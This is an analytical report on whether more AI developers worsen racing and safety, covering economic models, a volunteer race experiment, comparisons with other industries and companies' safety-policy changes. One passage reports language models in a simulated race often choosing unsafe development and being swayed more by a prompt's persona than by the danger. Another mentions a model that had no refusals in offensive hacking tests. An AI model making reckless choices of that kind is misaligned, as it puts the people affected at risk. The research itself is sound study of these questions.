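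More developers make this kind of restraint less effective. By Gan's formulas, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. If it is worth less, they speed up. With two developers the condition always holds. With three the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and Gan assumes it is worth exactly three times. With four it must be worth more than eight times as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and find that a credible promise to go slowly can lead competitors to slow down. Such a promise is probably easier to believe when there are only a few developers to watch.

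Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model the threshold stays at 8.3 per cent and the race continues. Audits could still lower the risk by leading developers to do more safety research. If all three raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. They would also put more into capability research, which undoes part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 per cent. Gan does not model how well the audits work, so this comparison can't show whether the accord is worth having.

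### Why full openness would slow the race

In the same paper, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, the developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. They would all have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. The threshold would fall to 0.25 per cent a month, and the takeoff period would last 69 months, with a 6 per cent probability of catastrophe. If speed stopped affecting who wins but the developers kept their findings to themselves, the period would last 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 per cent.

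Developers would not hurry to make a discovery if rivals would have it the same day. For the same reason, no company would choose to share its discoveries immediately unless others did too, and investors would have less reason to fund the research. Someone would have to impose sharing on all developers, which would be about as difficult as imposing a limit on the speed of AI development.

Real releases are far from this ideal. Gan mentions that they come late, developers keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign competitors. Open-weight releases usually share a finished model but much less about how to make the next one. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open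 Source Initiative's definition requires.

Developers are also becoming less open. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises an analysis by the research company RedMonk. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, never released those of Behemoth and has since made Muse Spark a closed model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2. RedMonk finds that delays are generally growing and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety reviews to business. Delayed or restricted releases help other developers follow the leaders, but they leave most of the prize in place, so the leaders have little reason to slow down.

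### How quickly rivals catch up

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives some idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months on average in October 2025. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a different measure of the gap, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a fixed set of benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, when the gap was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

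The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

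Developers who have a model's weights also need enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of at least 64 chips to serve it. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower on a common index than the best overall. A university with a small cluster is therefore further behind than the headline figure suggests.

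A short lag makes being first less valuable. With Gan's value for κ, a four-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.35. But a short lag also gives the leader less room to be careful, since a developer that paused for four months could expect open-weight models to catch up. The followers might slow down too if they depend on the leaders. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of illicitly training on the outputs of American models. If that is how they keep up, a pause by the leaders would leave them with less to copy.

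Most of these followers are wealthy companies, and public compute for researchers had little to do with their success. China is a partial exception. According to @IT, it supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Such support comes much closer than university programmes do to adding well-supplied developers to the race.

### The case for having more developers

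Gan, Jensen and colleagues, and Polborn all count the harm from a disaster, but not the harm from a winner that abuses its position. A single dominant developer therefore looks better in these models than it might be in reality. Someone who fears that a company or government with unrivalled AI could ignore courts and elections may reasonably accept some more risk of an accident to prevent that. Nobody has good estimates of either danger, which explains much of the disagreement between people who worry about concentrated power and people who worry about proliferation.

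Merging developers might not end the race. *Should there be just one western AGI project* predicts that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers and be easier to protect from theft, because there would be less to guard. But the United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up in response. The essay also raises the possibility that competition sometimes leads developers to outdo one another on safety, which a merger would end.

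Having more developers, particularly open ones, also allows more scrutiny. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This finding is useful to Mozilla, but criminals can download the same model.

The same goes for the lack of restrictions. When attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, closed models refused to help with the defence because of their safeguards, so the company used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded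 it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI acknowledges the benefits of private hosting and of models that no provider can shut down, but calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

Most research that scrutinizes AI models does not require open weights for the newest ones. Evaluators can examine those under supervision, and scientists can learn a great deal from year-old models. The need for scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to release weights openly in general, but a weaker reason to release each new model's weights as soon as possible.

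Relying on a few developers also creates single points of failure. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks and hospitals all use the same few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Having more developers helps with this kind of failure but can make others more likely. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If a failure means an outage and customers can switch to another developer, customers are stranded only if all three fail, and the chance of that is about one in 8,000. If any single failure is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is 14 per cent, nearly three times the risk with one developer. Flaws shared between developers would also remove much of the protection against outages.

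### Policies that avoid the racing objection

Lending compute to universities puts hardly any competitive pressure on frontier developers. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) finds that in a winner-takes-all race with costly research, only the most competitive teams take part. A grant of a few dozen chips does not lead a university to join. Its researchers may still discover something that makes frontier models more capable, but if they publish it, every developer gets it at about the same time, so none gains a lead.

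Access to finished models adds little pressure either. A business that uses a model to answer customers' letters does not compete with the model's developer. In Tsoy's analysis, competition among such businesses tends to increase spending on preventing ordinary errors.

Ownership can also spread without more developers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI within a framework set by government, while people and institutions around the world buy their shares. Poor countries would need help to buy shares, and small shareholders have little control over a company. But an investor with equal stakes in every developer gains nothing when one wins at another's expense, and so has some reason to prefer that they all slow down.

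Sharing can even take developers out of the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a finding by Stafford and Trager that a leader may be willing to give some of its technology to a weaker rival that agrees to stop competing, as long as the two are not too close in capability. This deal resembles the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would appeal most to countries that want the benefits of AI more than they want their own AI industry.

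The objection applies fully to a government that pays for a new frontier developer and tells it to catch up, but hardly at all to a national model on a modest scale. The 4,096 chips that India lent to Sarvam AI were about a quarter of 1 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The effect of the EU's gigafactories would depend on who used them. If a single company used all 100,000 chips in a gigafactory for one training run, it might become another competitor near the frontier, but this would not happen if hundreds of companies and laboratories shared the chips. The European Commission could rule out the first case by limiting how much of a gigafactory any one tenant may use.

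## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

The effect of a new rival on safety depends partly on how people respond to competition, and that response is an assumption in formal models, not a measurement. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on frontier developers, so researchers have put volunteers into simplified races, and economists have studied industries where they can measure both competition and safety.

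### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe development, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

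The winner, but not the loser, risked losing all their earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected each player's attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how the player raced. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 players in the analysis, 56 per cent of choices in each group were unsafe.

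In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe. But 69 per cent of participants in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in unsafe choices between the groups is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can win with a single unsafe move. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, that move carries a risk of only 10 per cent even in the 90 per cent group, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. All three groups therefore had a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than their rivals.

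Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. If a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when their rival had just made an unsafe choice. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers had matched players at random, so a pair's shared level probably came from the players' influence on each other in earlier rounds, and the ratio of 1.3 may understate that influence.

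The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

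Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. It also had no hazard externality, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. People took the risk anyway, which suggests that a race can make them careless even when only they would be harmed.

The risk of a shared catastrophe could make players more cautious or less. Some might hold back to avoid hurting others. Others might take more risks because other people would suffer part of the harm, or because they expected to suffer from a rival's disaster whatever they did. An experiment in which players can lose only a few pounds of their own money can't show which reaction would be stronger.

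The experiment is better evidence on whether people copy a rival's carelessness when they can see it. The players saw each other's choices after every round, but AI developers learn about each other's safety work late and incompletely.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for human players. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent, but it chose the unsafe option almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players had hardly reacted to the maximum risk.

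The prompt's description of the company's executive affected the models' choices even more. When Pham and colleagues changed it from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players and found no consistent effect of adding rivals, but the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

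Language models are therefore poor substitutes for the people who run AI companies. The results matter more for companies that let AI agents make business decisions, because a sentence in an agent's instructions could affect its decisions more than the actual danger does.

### What customers want from a test or a hospital

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages have to compete on service, and most owners want their cars to pass. An owner whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

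Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. A station's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Since the average pass rate was 93 per cent, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed got a pass. After they accounted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.09 points.

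Many things could cause such a small average difference. The comparisons between types of station and car are more convincing, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits them all. Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Cars built from 2001 onwards must meet a stricter standard that makes cheating harder, and for them nearby rivals made no difference. For older cars, each nearby rival added about 0.25 points to the pass rate. Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

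The state tried to enforce its rules, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and revoking the licences of 66 stations. But a false pass pleases both the garage and the driver, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't know about it.

English hospitals also competed at fixed prices after 2006, when the National Health Service (NHS) began letting patients choose where to have planned treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. A 10 per cent fall in market concentration was associated with a fall of about 3 per cent in the death rate. Heart-attack patients usually go where the ambulance takes them, so the economists used these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (2016) found that heart bypass patients paid more attention to hospitals'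 death rates once they had a choice.

Garages and hospitals both had to attract customers through quality, but for drivers that meant getting a certificate, whereas patients wanted to survive. For competition to improve quality, customers also need to be able to see it. In the 1990s, NHS hospitals competed differently, by negotiating prices with public buyers who could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that competition in those years shortened waiting times and raised death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals had apparently shifted effort toward waiting times and away from aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

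Fixed prices alone don't guarantee a good result either. Among older patients treated in American hospitals at prices set by the government, Kessler and McClellan (2000) found that competition reduced deaths, while Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) found that it increased them in the Los Angeles area.

There is also evidence that competition discourages misconduct. A research summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), reports that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that broke the rules did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only where competition was strong. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from New York, because injured workers cost their employer money and customers may leave a company after a scandal, whereas drivers have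 a reason to seek out a lenient garage.

Much may also depend on how companies respond to a newcomer. In a formal model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small companies is not vulnerable to misconduct if those companies specialise when new ones enter. So a new AI developer that made models only for hospitals might put less pressure on its rivals than one that copied their general-purpose chatbots.

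### Speed and quality in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to measure quality objectively, which researchers can rarely do for the safety of an AI model.

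They first predicted how many citations each protein's structure would get, using features of the protein that scientists would have known in advance. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The structures at the 90th percentile were 60 per cent more likely to be part of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

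Quality may be lower for promising proteins because they are harder to work on. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at government-funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell much less as proteins became more promising, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline.

They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that another team was probably working on it expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was. Yet the biologists who imagined a rival planned only 3.4 per cent less checking, as measured by an index of six precautions such as repeating key experiments. They may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks, or those without a rival may have expected to spend much of their extra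 six months on other things. A survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave broadly similar results.

Structures that turned out to be in a race were not measurably worse than others of similar complexity, a result that fits the argument less well. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the races visible afterwards measure that fear poorly. They find large effects when they predict competition from whether a protein is human, since human proteins attract more teams. This approach is reasonable, but it assumes that structures of human proteins do not differ in quality for any other reason.

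The penalty for losing a scientific race is modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the same economists found that the slower team gets 21 per cent fewer citations. If a penalty of this size makes scientists hurry, a developer that expects to lose most of a market has a much stronger reason to hurry.

Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and usually required starting a new experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also do extra work to correct a model that gives poor answers, but they can't undo a catastrophe that the model has already helped someone cause.

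### Thin profits at banks and airlines

Competition can also make companies less careful by leaving them with less to lose. A banking licence, or charter, is valuable if its owners expect years of comfortable profits, which they would lose if the bank failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had lowered the value of American charters, and that banks had responded by taking more risks and holding less capital. Deposit insurance made this easier because insured customers have little reason to leave a risky bank. Keeley's working paper describes data on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986 that supported the argument.

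Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) pointed out an effect in the other direction. Competition between banks lowers the interest that borrowers pay, and borrowers with cheaper loans have less need to take risks to repay them. A bank's loans could therefore become safer even as its profits fall.

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) uses the end of laws that had kept American banks out of one another's states to find out which effect is larger. From 1982 to 1995, states opened their borders at different times, often to only a few other states at first. Banks also prefer to expand nearby, so if California admitted banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California would face more new competition than those in the north. This let the economists compare banks in the same state and year, so a recession that hit a whole state would not distort the results.

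The sample covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. When a bank went from fairly low competition (the 25th percentile) to fairly high (the 75th), the volatility of its share price and the average loss on its worst trading days both rose by about 50 per cent. Profits fell, and banks relied more on unfamiliar customers and on business other than lending.

Share prices mainly reflect the danger to a bank's owners. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), an older study of the same reforms, found that banks had fewer bad loans afterwards. Both results could be right. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which thinner margins lead banks to choose safer loans but also leave them a smaller cushion against losses, so they become less stable anyway. An AI developer could be in the same position if it took more care with each test but had less time to fix what the tests found.

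Competition also seems to have made banks more honest. In *Competition and Bank Opacity*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016) studied the same reforms and found that banks facing more competition manipulated their accounts less. A company can therefore be more open about its risks without taking fewer of them.

American airlines faced a similar shock in 1978, when Congress let them choose their own fares and routes. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found no sign that flying had become more dangerous, despite critics' fears that airlines would save money on maintenance. Accident rates had continued to fall. But in a 1990 study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small.

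Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and staff and make headlines. But Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that a fatal crash cost an airline's shareholders only about 1 per cent of the company's value on average, much less than the harm to society, so the market alone would probably not have kept flying safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set maintenance standards after 1978 and could ground any airline that ignored them.

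A strict regulator does not always prevent a race. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to stop airlines from switching to a more efficient Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the crashes, and that the FAA had left too much of the checking to Boeing's employees. One case can't show how often this happens, but Boeing had only one close rival, which suggests that competition can create this pressure even between two companies.

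### Which of these industries does frontier AI resemble?

The cases differ in what customers can see, who suffers when something goes wrong and how well a regulator enforces a minimum.

| Industry | Can customers judge safety? | Who bears the harm? | Enforced minimum | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Drivers mostly want a pass | People who breathe the exhaust | Weak for older cars | Slightly more false passes |
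| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Buyers saw only waiting times | Patients | Yes | More deaths |
| Structural biology | Only after publication | Later researchers | Little | Faster work of lower quality |
| American banks | Insured depositors need not | Owners, insurers and taxpayers | Capital rules | Probably more risk |
| American airlines | Mostly after a crash | Passengers, crew and the airline | Strict | No visible overall decline |

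Customers of frontier developers are more like the NHS buyers of the 1990s than the patients of 2006. They can compare prices, speed and test scores, but they can't tell how carefully a developer has looked for rare dangers. Publishing comparable safety results might therefore make competition good for safety. But a large hospital treats hundreds of heart attacks a year, enough for its death rate to indicate the quality of its care. Catastrophes caused by AI would be too rare to measure safety this way, so customers would have to rely on tests, which developers could learn to do well on without making their models safer.

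New York's garages resemble the organisations that test AI models more than they resemble the developers. If developers can choose who evaluates their models, a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies, whose customers are the companies they rate, have shown a similar pattern. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market. More competition among AI evaluators could therefore make their reports less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

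The harm from AI can fall on customers, on strangers or, in the worst case, on everyone, including the developer. New York garage owners breathe the city's air too, but passing one car that should fail its emissions test makes no noticeable difference to it. A developer's decision about a dangerous model might make a large difference to its own fate, which is a reason to expect developers to take more care than the garage owners did. But this may not be enough, as in banking, where owners can lose only what they have invested and other people pay for any losses beyond that.

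The FAA has to approve each new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. American AI developers don't face a regulator like this, and copying the FAA would be difficult. Aviation authorities learned what to require from decades of accident investigations, and aircraft of one type behave much alike. AI developers replace their models within months, and nobody can yet list all the ways a model might fail.

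In New York, the first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and each further one mattered less. Several frontier AI developers are already within months of one another, so if AI is similar, most of the pressure already exists and one more developer would add little. But the newest stations responded most strongly to their rivals, so a newcomer might be less careful than the developers it joins. The comparison is weakest on what the winner gets, because the stations were competing for ordinary repair work, whereas some AI developers believe the leader could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

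Financial strain may matter as much as the number of rivals. Rose's results suggest watching developers that are short of money, particularly small ones. Losses alone don't reliably show which developers these are, because investors have been willing to cover AI companies' losses for years. A developer that struggles to raise its next round of funding is more like a failing airline, and it may be tempted to release a model early to impress investors.

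## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Investors, customers and rivals can push a developer to hurry, but companies rarely explain how they decided when to release a model. Outsiders have to rely on evidence that becomes public, such as how much time testers had, how many people and chips were assigned to safety, changes to safety policies, late or missing safety reports, and delayed or cancelled releases.

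Most of this evidence has more than one explanation. A company may shorten its tests because it has automated them or because a rival is about to launch. Delaying a model is better evidence of caution than a promise, because the delay sets the company back, but models are late for many reasons. The company's own account helps only a little, since companies are reluctant to admit that they skimped on safety and like to take credit for caution.

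### Testing time and safety staff at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released a few days after the article. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

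Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can repeat overnight what took people weeks, and OpenAI had learned a lot about testing since 2023. It also knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from o3. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, and one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

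In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its compute to a new team for aligning superintelligent systems, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to new products. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. Products and safety research compete for chips, but the leaders also left after a long dispute over how Sam Altman ran the company, so competition with other developers was probably not the only cause.

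David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. But he mainly blamed the company's culture, especially its confidence that it could fix problems as they came up. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a passage in which Robinson said he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

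If Robinson is right, OpenAI would still be careless without rivals, although it would have more time to hire such people and learn from them. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In the same month it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Departures like these are a sign of conflict inside the company but a poor measure of how much safety work it does, because it may have hired other people.

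### Models released before their safety reports

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a report on their safety tests and the results. In 2025 several of these reports came late or never appeared. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first safety information about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report six weeks later.

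Google called the March version of Gemini experimental, though the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside the company could see the results yet.

A late report meant that customers and researchers had to judge the model without the test results in its first weeks, when it attracted the most attention, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. Competition is a plausible cause, because waiting for the report could delay the launch. This explanation fits xAI best, since it was a newcomer trying to catch up, much like the new garages in New York that responded most strongly to nearby rivals. Google could easily have paid for more people to write its report, so its delay looks more like a choice of priorities. At OpenAI,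 the problem was that the company itself decided which models needed a report.

### Policies that refer to rivals

Some companies' safety policies also take competition into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the policies of 13 organisations as of October 2025. At least six let the organisation consider other developers' models when deciding how strong its own safeguards should be. Only some of these passages are competitor clauses in the full sense.

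| Company | When it added the passage | What the passage allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 for extreme emergencies, widened in October 2024 | Weaker safeguards if a rival reaches, or is about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
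| Google DeepMind | February 2025, narrowed that September | Weaker security if public models with less security can do much the same | No specific ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it | Unclear how Meta judges this |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | No specific ones |
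| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which may include rival models | No specific ones |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first policies in February 2025 because they had promised governments they would do so by then, so the timing is weak evidence of growing pressure on them. It is stronger evidence for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had policies and added the passages when revising them.

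Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them. Neither company mentions cost. But Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards can be expensive and slow, and that companies may worry about falling behind.

To use such a clause properly, a company would have to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. Judging how dangerous a model is can be difficult even for the company that made it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed one of its thresholds, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because users can't see some of them.

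The company would also have to show that weaker safeguards would add little danger, and how much they add depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may not know that an unprotected model exists, may find a better-known one easier to use, or may get further by using both. Bad medical advice does more harm as more people receive it, so a second careless company makes it worse. Each additional model that might escape human control also adds to the overall risk.

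OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival would slow a race to the bottom without stopping it. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a comparable model at 4, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 5. The least careful company would then set the standard for the others. Meta's test could fail if two companies had equally dangerous models, because each could argue that the catastrophe might happen without its own, and neither model would count as critical.

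Williams and colleagues list no case in which a company has used such a clause. The clauses are therefore good evidence that some companies expect this pressure and want the freedom to respond to it, but not that they have weakened anything yet.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, with the exceptions above, its safety policy had committed it to hold back models above certain levels of capability until it had good enough safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the revised policy instead made a conditional promise to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

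The old competitor clause applied only if a rival was careless. Under the new wording, Anthropic need not delay if a rival is close behind, even one that is just as careful. This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Since the leading developers are often only months apart, the condition for a delay may rarely be met, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic believes it has been met.

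Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors pressed ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A strict commitment is also hard to apply when it is difficult to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. That difficulty may have contributed to the change, but it would not alone explain a condition about having a lead.

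The change came during a dispute with the US government over Anthropic's refusal to allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The dispute does not explain the new policy well, since Anthropic did not give in on those uses. But it shows how little one company's refusal may achieve. A few days after the policy change, the government cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

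Max Tegmark, founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years. On this view, competitive pressure is real but does little to excuse the companies, at least those that opposed rules binding everyone. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which supported a California safety law and argued for a stronger version.

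In an earlier case, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements eight days before it released the first model subject to them. The requirements no longer covered theft by some employees with access to its systems. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked what had triggered the change and how many employees it affected. Competition may well have played a part if Anthropic needed the change to release the model on time, but the timing matters less if the change merely corrected an unrealistic requirement.

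### Models that companies held back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and a chatbot, Claude, that was far better than anything they had seen. According to TIME, Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME judged that waiting had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

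This is weaker evidence than it seems about how companies behave under competitive pressure, because the pressure had hardly begun. Nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic could not have known what it was giving up. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT succeeded, and a year later its newest model was by some measures the most capable on the market.

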